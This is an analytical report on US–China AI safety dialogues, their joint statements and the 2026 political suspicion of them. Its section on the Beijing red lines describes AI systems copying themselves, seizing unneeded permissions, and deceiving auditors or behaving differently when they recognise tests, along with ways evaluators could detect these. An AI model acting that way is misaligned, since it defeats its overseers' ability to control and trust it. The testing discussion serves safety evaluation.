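Contact with Chinese experts became a public controversy on 29 April 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion at the Capitol on the existential threat of AI. The Chinese speakers joined online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). They were Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who had signed three IDAIS statements, and Zeng Yi, who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The other two panellists were Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal.

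Before Sanders's discussion of AI with American and Chinese scientists began, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked him for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Sanders replied that if Trump could meet with Xi, American and Chinese scientists could meet too, as Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports. Two weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold government talks on AI.

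Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* prints what the two men said. Zeng argued that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe and that the world isn't ready for it. Xue called the idea of a US–China race inaccurate and proposed "safe zones" where the two countries could work together, such as safety standards and technical protocols. He also described China's AI regulation favourably but admitted that it had weaknesses. Such remarks were normal for a scientists' dialogue but unusual in the Capitol. A month earlier, Sanders had introduced a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres.

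### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's report

Three weeks after the panel, the Bitcoin Policy Institute (BPI), a Washington think tank that campaigns for American leadership in computing, used it to open a report on foreign influence. BPI's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) makes three accusations about opposition to data centres:

- Chinese and Russian state media run stories against American data centres.
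- Neville Roy Singham, an American former technology executive living in Shanghai, funds US nonprofits that repeat Beijing's positions.
- Foreign billionaires, chiefly Hansjörg Wyss of Switzerland and Alan Parker of Britain, have put more than $2 billion into American advocacy groups through their foundations.

The evidence varies a good deal. The state media stories are public. For Singham's network, the institute relies mainly on tax filings and a 2023 New York Times investigation, which found that the network's groups share staff and offices and publish each other's articles. The claim that the Chinese government is the network's "ultimate paymaster" comes from a Delhi police charge sheet, which is an accusation rather than a court finding.

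The section on billionaires is the report's weakest. The $2 billion covers all kinds of advocacy over many years, and the report's figure for groups that actively oppose data centres is a little over $39 million, about 2% of that. The report also presents the timing of Sanders's bill as suspicious because it appeared 107 days after a public letter from more than 230 organisations, but Sanders could have read the letter and agreed with it.

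The institute calls both Chinese panellists government affiliates. Xue does advise the State Council, China's cabinet, and leads a government expert committee on AI. The institute's report claims he brought Beijing's case against export controls to the Senate platform, but his remarks as published by Pekingnology don't mention them. It also says he made the same case on Chinese state television less than three months before the panel, but the interview took place fourteen months before it.

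Sam Lyman, the report's author, had been Bessent's chief speechwriter at the Treasury and had worked for a company that builds data infrastructure. Lyman was not a disinterested investigator, though this doesn't make the report wrong. Lyman did not claim to have proved that the three groups were working together, and left that question to law enforcement and the intelligence agencies.

The report does not mention Open Philanthropy, Tallinn, IDAIS or Concordia AI. Nor does it mention that the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, has funded work on China. It accepts that the United States and China may one day have to negotiate about AI safety, but says that until then "an honest conversation about AI safety requires filtering any foreign influence". If officials took that literally, a Track II dialogue would be hard to defend, since its purpose is to let each side hear the other's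 arguments.

Singham denies working at the Chinese Communist Party's direction (The Washington Times, 2026). Three groups he has funded, The People's Forum, BreakThrough News and Tricontinental, did not immediately respond to NOTUS for its article *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*. In the same article, Lindsay Owens, who runs a left-leaning think tank, said Americans were angry about their communities and electricity bills and called the accusation "a conspiracy theory and nothing else". Ryan Fedasiuk of the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute wants the data centres built but warned against dismissing public anxiety about AI as fake.

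### From the report to the authorities

On 10 June Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate. His letter (Cotton 2026) has two footnotes, which cite the Bitcoin Policy Institute's report and the New York Times. He writes that "various investigations" have found that the Chinese government ultimately funds the Singham network, which makes the Delhi police's accusation sound much better established than it is.

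Cotton also complained that one speaker on the Sanders panel came from Tsinghua, which the letter describes as a centre of military research. Tsinghua is Brookings' partner in its AI dialogue, and two of the four IDAIS conveners teach there. The letter didn't mention either dialogue, but its argument about Tsinghua would apply to both.

House committee chairmen Jason Smith (Ways and Means) and John Moolenaar (select committee on China) asked the IRS in April to examine groups with ties to the Chinese Communist Party, according to the Ways and Means Committee's *Chairmen Smith, Moolenaar Call on IRS to Examine CCP-Linked Organizations* (2026). In July, Smith's committee subpoenaed the three Singham-funded groups, which had objected on legal grounds to handing over documents. The committee replied that the First Amendment doesn't shield an organisation from every inquiry by Congress.

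Smith and Moolenaar wrote to the IRS again on 23 September, once more about data centres. According to *Investigations of US Nonprofits*, a list kept by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), they asked whether certain nonprofits had broken the terms of their tax exemption by "peddling disinformation campaigns against U.S. data center construction". They cited the Bitcoin Policy Institute and OpenAI, which itself needs data centres, and accused the Party for Socialism and Liberation, which Singham has supported, of leading campaigns against data centres.

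Democrats on the Senate Finance Committee (2026) had already objected to reports that the Treasury was planning to target left-leaning nonprofits. They pointed out that federal law bars senior executive officials from asking the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. That law doesn't stop members of Congress, including Smith and Moolenaar, from asking.

The cases most like AI dialogues are about climate change. In August, four Republican members of Congress asked for an investigation of California's dealings with China and mentioned that the Hewlett Foundation, a large American grantmaker, had helped to pay for or arrange some of them. In September, the House Oversight Committee wrote to Bloomberg Philanthropies about its support for Energy Foundation China, worried that climate activists might be "knowingly or unknowingly acting as agents of the CCP". Both cases involve American donors and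 US–China work on a danger that both countries face, and Congress could ask the same questions about AI. None of the listed letters from mid-June to mid-October 2026 went to Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund or SAIF.

### The attacks on effective altruism

The administration's own attacks were aimed more closely at the people who fund AI safety. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) collects several from September. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to strong-arm the military, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called its ideology dangerous.

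These attacks targeted a set of beliefs, especially the belief that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and came as the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Lee recounts that Trump called efforts to restrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only help China. The quoted remarks include no evidence that any donor was working for China and do not mention grants for dialogues.

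Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor that the movement's name "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point" but defended its goal, according to The Next Web.

In the same month, Trump agreed with Xi to hold further official talks about AI. The administration was itself evidently willing to discuss AI risks with China, but objected to private campaigns to slow American companies down. A donor that pays for both dialogues and campaigns for a slowdown will find the two hard to separate in public. It could at least fund them through different organisations and not ask dialogue participants to endorse the campaign.

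### What suspicion has changed

Contact continued after the September attacks. Maxwell reports that Concordia AI's October trip included OpenAI, companies in New York and Washington, and an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley. Google DeepMind had also joined discussions that Concordia hosted. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia said that the Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did. People at some of the leading companies were therefore still willing to meet a Chinese group openly, though these meetings do not show whether donors and officials were equally willing.

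The visible changes in funding are weak evidence that donors became afraid. Open Philanthropy described its SAIF grants vaguely and changed its name before the 2026 campaign, and the Packard Foundation's first grant to SAIF also came before it. Packard halved its grant in 2026, but the money came from a different programme, which may fully explain the reduction.

Public records don't show the most important effects of legal limits and political suspicion. Funders don't publish the proposals they turn down as politically risky, and a grant page doesn't show whether someone deleted a sentence about China. A professor who no longer wants to be seen at a dialogue can cite a scheduling conflict. Foundations' tax returns for 2026, most of them due in 2027, will list grant recipients but not rejected applicants. Funders could provide some of the missing information by publishing how many China-related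 proposals they rejected and why, without naming the applicants. Organisers could count how many invitations people declined each year.

New disclosure rules may have a more measurable effect. In July the House Ways and Means Committee took up bills that would make tax-exempt groups disclose foreign funding (Cohn, 2026, *House Republicans target tax-exempt groups with latest bills*). The Bitcoin Policy Institute had asked for a similar requirement. Such a law might well cover money from Tallinn, an Estonian, and from the Minderoo Foundation in Australia. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already publishes Tallinn's grants and Brookings has named Minderoo, so neither would have much to reveal. A group that has promised a foreign donor anonymity would have to break the promise or give up the money.

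## Judging the joint statements

The joint statements are the easiest product of these dialogues to judge because anyone can read them. IDAIS had produced five by mid-2026. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists 58 people who signed at least one of the first four, about 25 of them based in mainland China.

### What the scientists signed

The first statement was published on 31 October 2023, after a meeting near Oxford that CHAI dated to earlier that month. The 19 signatories included Bengio, Russell and Max Tegmark from the West, and Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and HongJiang Zhang, who chaired the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, from China. They agreed that AI may threaten humanity's existence within decades. The statement was new mainly because senior scientists from both countries said this together.

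The signatories asked governments to make developers register any model above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits. They wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety. They also called for red lines but listed none. Any system that crossed one was to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies, which is impossible if thousands of people have already downloaded its weights.

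The Beijing meeting of 10–11 March 2024 produced the list of red lines that had been missing. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined Bengio and Russell, and the Chinese signatories included Yao, Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu. Thirteen of the 24 signatories were Chinese. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) kept the demand for a third of research spending and added a penalty. A country would have access to global markets only if an international audit found that its AI rules met a common standard. This is probably the least realistic demand in the series, because Washington and Beijing would both have to let outsiders judge their laws.

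The scientists turned to enforcement in Venice on 5–8 September 2024. Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Mary Robinson signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), as did Yao, Fu, Xue and Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist. The statement introduces "early-warning thresholds", levels of ability that suggest a model may be nearing a red line. If a model passed a threshold, its developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. Governments would set up an international body to coordinate emergency plans and incident reports.

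The Venice signatories also wanted research on verification, so that one country could eventually check another's claims about large training runs, perhaps through mechanisms built into AI chips. They asked governments and philanthropists to pay for it, so the statement was partly an appeal to people like those who had funded the meeting. Futurism complained that the text was much clearer about remedies than about risks. That is a fair criticism of the text on its own, but it does refer readers to the Beijing red lines.

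The Shanghai statement of 22–25 July 2025 mostly resembled earlier ones. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed it, alongside Yao, Fu, Xue and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun. They asked developers to test advanced models before release and monitor them afterwards, and called for red lines from governments that others could verify and research into systems that are safe by design. Earlier statements had described loss of control mostly as a future danger, but these signatories wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety efforts.

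The London meeting of 17–19 April 2026 shifted the focus to threats from criminals and terrorists. Tsinghua University lists the four conveners, Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Russell, among the signatories. The signatories asked governments and developers to agree on what level of hacking ability in a model would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write these thresholds into a "legal compact" instead of relying on promises. They wanted developers to check the identity of people who use the most dangerous models and to give defenders access first. They also recommended removing hazardous biology from the training data of models with published weights, and making screening of synthetic DNA orders compulsory.

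Under the London text, the United States and China have a particular responsibility for coordination. The two versions of the text that Tsinghua AIR published also differ in their opening demand. In the English version, states should "commit to prevention efforts", which each could do alone, while in the Chinese version they should commit to working together.

The London signatories also forecast that within a year, people with very few resources would have some of the hacking abilities that only states used to have. Readers can check this in April 2027, but they should decide beforehand what would count as the forecast coming true.

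### The Beijing red lines and how to test them

The wording of the five red lines matters for testing. Three of them forbid an AI system from being *able* to do something. The line on power seeking forbids actions, and the one on weapons concerns how much a system helps people. A developer can therefore cross some of these lines by building a model that is capable of a forbidden act, even if the model has never carried it out.

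**Replication and improvement.** No system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and assist. To test copying, an evaluator could put an AI agent on a sealed network with its own weights and a spare server, tell it to stay running, and see whether a second working copy appears. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that Chinese researchers have tried to quantify this risk. In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models for risks including self-replication and found none that crossed its own red lines.

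The Beijing wording is stricter than such a threshold. Copying files and starting programs is ordinary work for a coding agent in late 2026, so a capable open-weight model with a suitable server could probably copy itself. Self-improvement is harder to judge. AI companies use models to help write the code for newer ones, which the red line permits as long as people approve and assist. The wording doesn't define how much human involvement counts as assistance.

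**Power seeking.** No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". An evaluator could give an agent a simulated office job and count how often it takes passwords, money or permissions that the task doesn't require. Someone still has to decide what "unduly" means. A test can show that a model has crossed this line, but it can't prove that the model never will, because a model that behaves well in a thousand simulations may still behave badly in the next one.

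**Weapons.** Under this red line, no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. The natural test is a controlled trial in which two groups of novices plan a harmless but similar laboratory task, one with only the internet and the other with the model as well. According to the London signatories, controlled studies had already found that models helped substantially with virology protocols, and by mid-2025 models could help non-experts with some steps of the laboratory work. Whether models have crossed the line depends on how large an increase is "substantial" and whether help with part of the work counts. The red line also forbids AI systems to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions, which is odd because those treaties bind states.

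**Cyberattacks.** Under this red line, no system should be able to independently carry out a cyberattack that causes serious financial loss. An evaluator can test for this by giving a model only a starting point in a replica of a company's network, then estimating what the damage would have cost. Models have reached this line more clearly than any other. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, report that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws. Later that month, the London signatories wrote that leading systems could do this in every major operating system and browser. In a July white paper, the Paris Peace Forum (2026) described criminals and state-linked groups trying to use models to carry out entire attacks. These accounts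 don't establish that a model has caused large losses without human direction, but the red line forbids even the ability to do so.

**Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines. Researchers could train a model to hide a dangerous skill, then test whether auditors can find it without being told about it. They could also compare a model's behaviour when it appears to be being tested with its behaviour when it doesn't. But models have become better at recognising tests, and a perfectly deceptive model would pass. Passing is therefore weaker evidence of safety for this line than for any other, and if a model crosses this line, its results for the other four become doubtful too.

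The Beijing statement does not specify what happens once a model reaches one of its red lines. Anthropic itself decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public, whereas the Oxford proposal would have required a government to shut the model down.

### Who keeps signing, and who never has

Six people signed all of the first four statements: Bengio, Russell, Yao, the law professor Gillian Hadfield, and two organisers, Adam Gleave and Fynn Heide. Zhang Ya-Qin is probably a seventh. He is missing from IDAIS's list of Venice signatories, but FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists him as one.

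Some institutions whose staff regularly signed the statements have stopped appearing on the lists. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had people on each of the first three lists, and Zhipu had one on the Beijing list and one on the Venice list, but neither had anyone on the Shanghai list. The US Commerce Department had put both on the Entity List earlier that year. Their staff could still have signed, and a change of host could explain the absences, but a funder should ask the organisers about them.

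Companies missing from the first four lists include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent and Moonshot AI. Some people met the scientists without signing. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese company 01.AI, was among the executives at the Beijing meeting, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Zhou Bowen, whose laboratory was a partner in the Shanghai meeting, attended it but is not on the list of signatories, though two of his researchers are.

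Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023, as did Zhang Ya-Qin. That statement is one sentence long and says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The three executives may be absent from the IDAIS statements because the organisers didn't invite them, but a chief executive has an obvious reason to prefer the shorter text, which doesn't ask companies for a third of their research budgets.

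A signature from someone with some control over others matters more than one from another professor. Wei Kai, who runs the AI institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, signed in Shanghai. The academy collects voluntary safety commitments from Chinese companies, and Concordia AI reported that the number taking part had risen from 17 to 22 that July.

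### Two texts with many more parties

The conference behind the Singapore Consensus of May 2025 included the companies that IDAIS lacks. Euronews (2025) reported that people from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic attended, along with leaders from 11 countries, including the United States and China. They agreed on research topics in assessing AI systems, building trustworthy ones and controlling them after release.

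Some of these subjects are close to the Beijing red lines. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has sections on tests for dangerous capabilities and on the risk of losing control. But agreeing that a question deserves study commits a company to very little, which probably explains the better attendance. The organisers did follow up with a second meeting in May 2026, after which they published the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), whose contributors include someone from the Chinese company Huawei.

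Governments signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. According to Today in the Markets, leading AI companies and 28 nations, including China, agreed there to work together on existential risks from advanced AI. The governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and promised to keep talking and meet again, but they set no red lines or spending targets.

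The Bletchley signatories partly kept their own promises by holding further summits and commissioning a series of scientific reports. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest report and 29 nations nominated advisers, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But adding more governments has not produced firmer promises. In February 2026, 86 countries, again including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that contained no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports.

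### Five questions for any statement

A reader can judge a joint statement by whether its main demand is specific, whether it names who must act, and whether anyone can check compliance. It also matters whether the signatories hold office or run laboratories, and whether anyone reported back.

The demand that developers and government funders spend a third of their research budgets on safety is specific but hard to check, because companies don't usually publish their safety budgets and would disagree about what belongs in them. A company could count training its model to follow instructions, which also improves the product. Of the signatories, Zhang Peng of Zhipu was the most clearly able to carry out the demand himself, but no public account of what Zhipu then spent on safety has come to light.

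Later signatories softened this demand. In Venice they asked for research funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global AI research spending, and in London they gave no figure.

| Text | Specific? | Names who must act? | Can anyone check? | Signatories with office or a laboratory? | Reported back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Yes: registration, audits, a third of spending | Yes: governments and developers | Partly: needs company accounts | Few: one research institute's chairman | None known |
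| Beijing, 2024 | Partly: five lines, no thresholds | Yes: regulators and developers | Partly: weak for power seeking and deception | Yes: Zhipu's chief executive | Only that officials were enthusiastic |
| Venice, 2024 | Partly: safety cases, no thresholds | Partly: relies on a body that doesn't exist | Partly: asks for research on how | Some: Zhipu's chief scientist, Singaporean officials | None known |
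| Shanghai, 2025 | Partly: testing and monitoring | Partly: "the international community" | Partly: asks for verifiable lines | Some: StepFun's co-founder, a state think tank | None known |
| London, 2026 | Mostly: delayed release, DNA screening | Yes: singles out the US and China | Partly: laws are public, company safeguards less so | The four conveners are academics | Too early |
| Singapore, 2025 | Partly: topics without budgets | No | Hardly: no targets | Leading companies took part | Yes: a second edition |
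| Bletchley, 2023 | No, apart from further meetings | Yes: the governments themselves | Partly: the meetings are public | Yes: governments | Yes: later summits and reports |

Adding up the answers would be a mistake. The Bletchley Declaration does well on the last two questions because the governments promised things that were easy to deliver. The London statement calls for much more, so governments are more likely to ignore it, but an official who wanted to act on it would know where to start.

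Checking is the hardest requirement to meet, because proof of safety may depend on access that companies refuse to give. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong suggests that scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere work out how to run independent checks without exposing model weights or trade secrets. Dong also warns that verification will not remove politics from AI, because someone still has to choose the red lines.

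### Is a signature worth anything?

Critics say these statements carry little weight because they are easy to sign. The statements bind nobody, and most signatories have no model to register and no large research budget to allocate. A professor can call for a legal agreement between the US and China without having to negotiate it.

Supporters reply that the signatures show Chinese experts publicly acknowledging the same risks as Western experts. This was useful to know because, as Sheehan wrote in 2024, it had been unclear for most of the previous five years whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared Western worries about extreme risks. The Oxford statement is also worded more strongly in Chinese than in English, so the Chinese signatories did not have a milder version to show at home. The English version says that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, while the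 Chinese version says it will. The Chinese version also requires developers to get regulators' approval, which is slightly stronger than the English requirement to satisfy them.

The statements are enough to refute an American who claims that no serious Chinese scientist worries about losing control of AI, but they can't prove that IDAIS caused the worry. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence, quotes China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun. In July 2023, three months before the first IDAIS meeting, Zhang told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button.

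The signatures don't show how common such views are in either country, because organisers choose whom to invite and people who disagree can stay away. It is also hard to infer from them what the Chinese government thinks. Many of the Chinese signatories work for state universities or institutes, and an outsider can't tell from a name on a list whether they took a personal risk by signing or knew that their superiors approved.

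The organisers offered little evidence of the government's views. They reported that senior officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" for the red lines, but did not name the officials or mention any commitments. Officials hosting prominent visitors might express enthusiasm out of politeness.

IDAIS could make its statements harder to ignore without making them binding. Before each meeting, it could publish what governments and companies had done about the demands from the last one. Signatories who run laboratories could say how much they spend on safety and how they define it. Those who declined would at least have to do so in front of their fellow signatories.

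## Judging lasting contacts and influence on governments

Besides a signed statement, donors who pay for dialogues usually hope that participants will stay in touch and that an idea from a meeting will eventually change what a government or an AI company does. Both outcomes are harder to judge than a published text, because most of the evidence is in private messages and briefings.

### How to trace an idea

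A convincing claim of influence requires that the idea came up in the private channel before officials adopted it, and that a particular person took it to them. Officials must also have done something with it that they were not already doing, and there must be no other source that explains their decision better.

Influence on governments is the hardest part to show. Suppose that experts at a dialogue recommend an emergency phone line in March, and two governments announce one in September. The timing is consistent with influence, but if a serious accident happened in July, the governments might have wanted a phone line anyway. An evaluator would have to find out whose advice officials were listening to before the announcement.

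Such claims can be graded instead of accepted or rejected outright. The evidence is strong if it covers all four parts. It is moderate if it traces the people and the idea most of the way but does not rule out another source that could have been enough on its own. It is weak if little more than the timing fits. Sometimes there is evidence of contact but none of influence.

Secrecy makes the dialogues' influence hard to judge. The deniability that Edelman values means a dialogue may have had influence that nobody will confirm. Secrecy also makes it easy to exaggerate that influence, and most public assessments come from participants. For example, in *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast from CISS, the Tsinghua centre that runs the Chinese side of the Brookings dialogue, Xiao Qian discussed whether Track II is "merely talking" with three guests who all had long experience of such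 dialogues, including one from Alibaba's research institute.

Lasting contact is easier to check than influence, because an evaluator can count repeat meetings and joint projects. By this measure, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has produced lasting contact, with 14 rounds in less than seven years. A harder test is whether participants still consult each other without a funded conference. Organisers could check this with a short survey a year after each meeting.

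### How CnAISDA came about

CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, is the best-documented case in which foreign contact may have had an effect. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language articles and Party documents.

The network brings together Tsinghua University, state-backed laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and research bodies under the industry ministry. One of those bodies, the China Center for Information Industry Development, had little to do with AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent industry and balance the safety researchers.

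In mid-2025 CnAISDA seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, and its listed address was at Tsinghua. Britain's institute had £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad. It did not test models itself, though some of its members did.

Singer and colleagues give most of the credit to a few "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote an idea inside a political system and wait for a good moment to get it adopted. They name Fu Ying, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, all of whom had signed at least one IDAIS statement. The four warned Chinese audiences as well as foreign ones. Yao, for example, told a Shanghai conference in July 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

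Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, before IDAIS existed. The idea of a national AI safety institute came later, from abroad. Britain and the United States announced theirs at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, with Chinese officials present. In June 2024, Max Tegmark, an IDAIS signatory whose institute funds work on China, raised the possibility of a Chinese safety institute at the Beijing academy's annual conference, and several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically.

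The next month, the Party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and websites appeared that purported to represent it. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations with a name for the institute very close to the final one. CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at a Paris AI summit event hosted by Xue's institute at Tsinghua and Yao's institute in Shanghai.

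The English version of its launch document calls for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. Five months earlier, Yao, Fu and Xue had signed the IDAIS statement from Venice, which also asks for early-warning thresholds. This is good evidence that the same people carried language from one body to the other. But the Chinese version mentions early warning but not thresholds, so the closest match is in the text meant for foreigners.

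Ideas also travelled from Chinese participants to Western ones. In July 2024, several Chinese institutions published a paper describing AI safety as a global public good, with Xue as lead drafter. Two months later, the Venice scientists used nearly the same phrase to title their statement. A funder who asks only what Chinese participants learned from Westerners would miss this.

A good rival explanation for CnAISDA is that other countries were setting up institutes and coordinating through them, and China wanted to take part. Singer and colleagues themselves think this was probably Beijing's main reason for backing the network. Chinese officials were at the summit where Britain announced its institute, so they did not need a donor to tell them about it. Britain's controversial decision to invite them may have mattered more than any private meeting.

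There is therefore moderate evidence that foreign contact in general shaped CnAISDA, but weak evidence that privately funded dialogues did. IDAIS probably gave the founders some of their vocabulary and improved their standing abroad, but China would probably have created a similar body without it. Singer and Guest, who co-wrote the study, also have reasons to welcome a finding that contact works, because Singer convenes Track II meetings and Guest works for IAPS, which advises organisers of dialogues.

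To strengthen the claim, someone would have to identify the officials who approved the network and ask what persuaded them. Fu said the network had government support, but it is unclear which part of the government provided it. Singer and colleagues think it might have come from the state planning commission.

They also see a possible effect on China's top leaders. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. This resembles what the CnAISDA group wanted, but Chinese officials talk about floods and epidemics in similar terms, so the wording doesn't show that any particular adviser influenced it.

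### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. If the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue helped prepare that statement, that contribution would be the most important result of any privately funded AI dialogue so far.

The claim is plausible because the dialogue had been discussing military AI for five years by then, and its American members included people who had recently worked in government. Chinese members come from an institute led by a former vice foreign minister. But when Hass asked in the Brookings podcast what Track II could achieve, Edelman answered in general terms, and neither man mentioned the nuclear statement. They may have been discreet, or may have thought the dialogue's part was too small to claim credit for.

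Concordia AI credits the governments. Its newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* says that the official talks in Geneva in May 2024 "produced" the agreement later that year. That is also possible, even though the Geneva talks went badly. But the agreement came six months after the talks, and that timing doesn't show that the talks led to it.

Neither explanation is needed to account for the American half of the statement. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France had made similar commitments. Shortly before the Geneva talks, Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited China and Russia to do the same. Private experts may have discussed the idea earlier, but by 2024 it was official American policy.

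The question is why Xi agreed. Xi gave up little by making the promise, since no leader wants to hand over the decision to start a nuclear war, and it came with no inspections. A dialogue could still have helped by convincing Chinese experts that the American request was sincere, or by finding wording that both armed forces could accept, but this kind of help leaves no public trace.

The published evidence for the dialogue's claim is weak. Most of the American officials who handled the statement left the government in January 2025, so a funder could ask them whether anyone from the dialogue briefed them, and some might be willing to answer. Brookings could also show dated notes to an evaluator in confidence.

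The subject came up again in November 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which covers far more than nuclear weapons. Military AI is the main subject of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, so its members might hope to be credited with some influence on the agreement.

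The Chinese account is narrower. Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a Xinhua report, says that Xi wants AI to stay "under human control" but does not mention an agreement on military decisions. American accounts of what Xi has accepted have gone further than Chinese ones before. According to CBS News, the White House said in September that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". Until Beijing confirms the military agreement, it is too early to ask who deserves credit for it.

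### Papers written together

Joint papers seem easier to count than influence because they have dates and author lists. The most prominent is "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress", which appeared in *Science* in May 2024. It has 25 authors, including all four IDAIS conveners and Xue Lan. It warns that AI could enable large-scale misuse or lead to an irreversible loss of human control.

The article and IDAIS probably both grew out of contacts that already existed. An early version of the article went online in October 2023, the same month as the first IDAIS meeting at Ditchley Park, so its authors had presumably begun work before they met there. The dialogue may have helped those contacts last.

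People in these circles have produced at least four joint works, listed below, not counting the IDAIS statements and conference documents such as the Singapore Consensus.

| Work | Year | Contributors include | What brought them together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article in Science on extreme AI risks | 2024 | Yao, Xue and Zhang; Bengio and Russell | Probably earlier contacts |
| Glossary of military AI terms | 2024 | The Brookings and Tsinghua teams | Their dialogue |
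| International AI Safety Report | 2025 | Zeng, Zhang and Kwan Yee Ng; Bengio | The British government, after its summit |
| *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* | 2026 | Brian Tse; Oxford researchers | Not published |

Bengio and Zhang collaborated on two of the four documents, though Zhang was a senior adviser on the international report and not one of its writers. Only the glossary clearly came out of a private dialogue, since the two teams wrote it as part of their meetings. The four documents consist of surveys, policy arguments and definitions, and none reports a joint experiment on AI models. Singer and colleagues mention one technical exercise, in which Singapore and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence tested AI systems for weaknesses together, but it did not involve Americans.

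A fuller count would take fairly little work. Of the 58 people who signed at least one of the first four IDAIS statements, about 25 are based in mainland China and about 33 elsewhere, which makes about 825 possible pairs with one person from each group. A researcher could search a publication database for each pair's joint papers and compare the years before and after the two first attended the same meeting. The researcher would need to count papers as well as pairs, because one article with 25 authors can create dozens of new pairs.

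An increase in joint papers after the first meeting would not prove that the meeting caused it, because Chinese work on AI safety grew rapidly in these years and joint papers might have increased anyway. The researcher would need a comparison group, ideally scientists who were invited to IDAIS but could not attend, and only the organisers know who they are.

### Concordia AI's American tour

Maxwell reports that Concordia AI met companies in New York and Washington on its October 2026 trip and briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's headquarters on China's approach to AI safety. It also took part in events around the United Nations General Assembly. Tse and Ng said they had discussed Chinese research, safety concerns and whether countries could coordinate to slow the development of more powerful systems.

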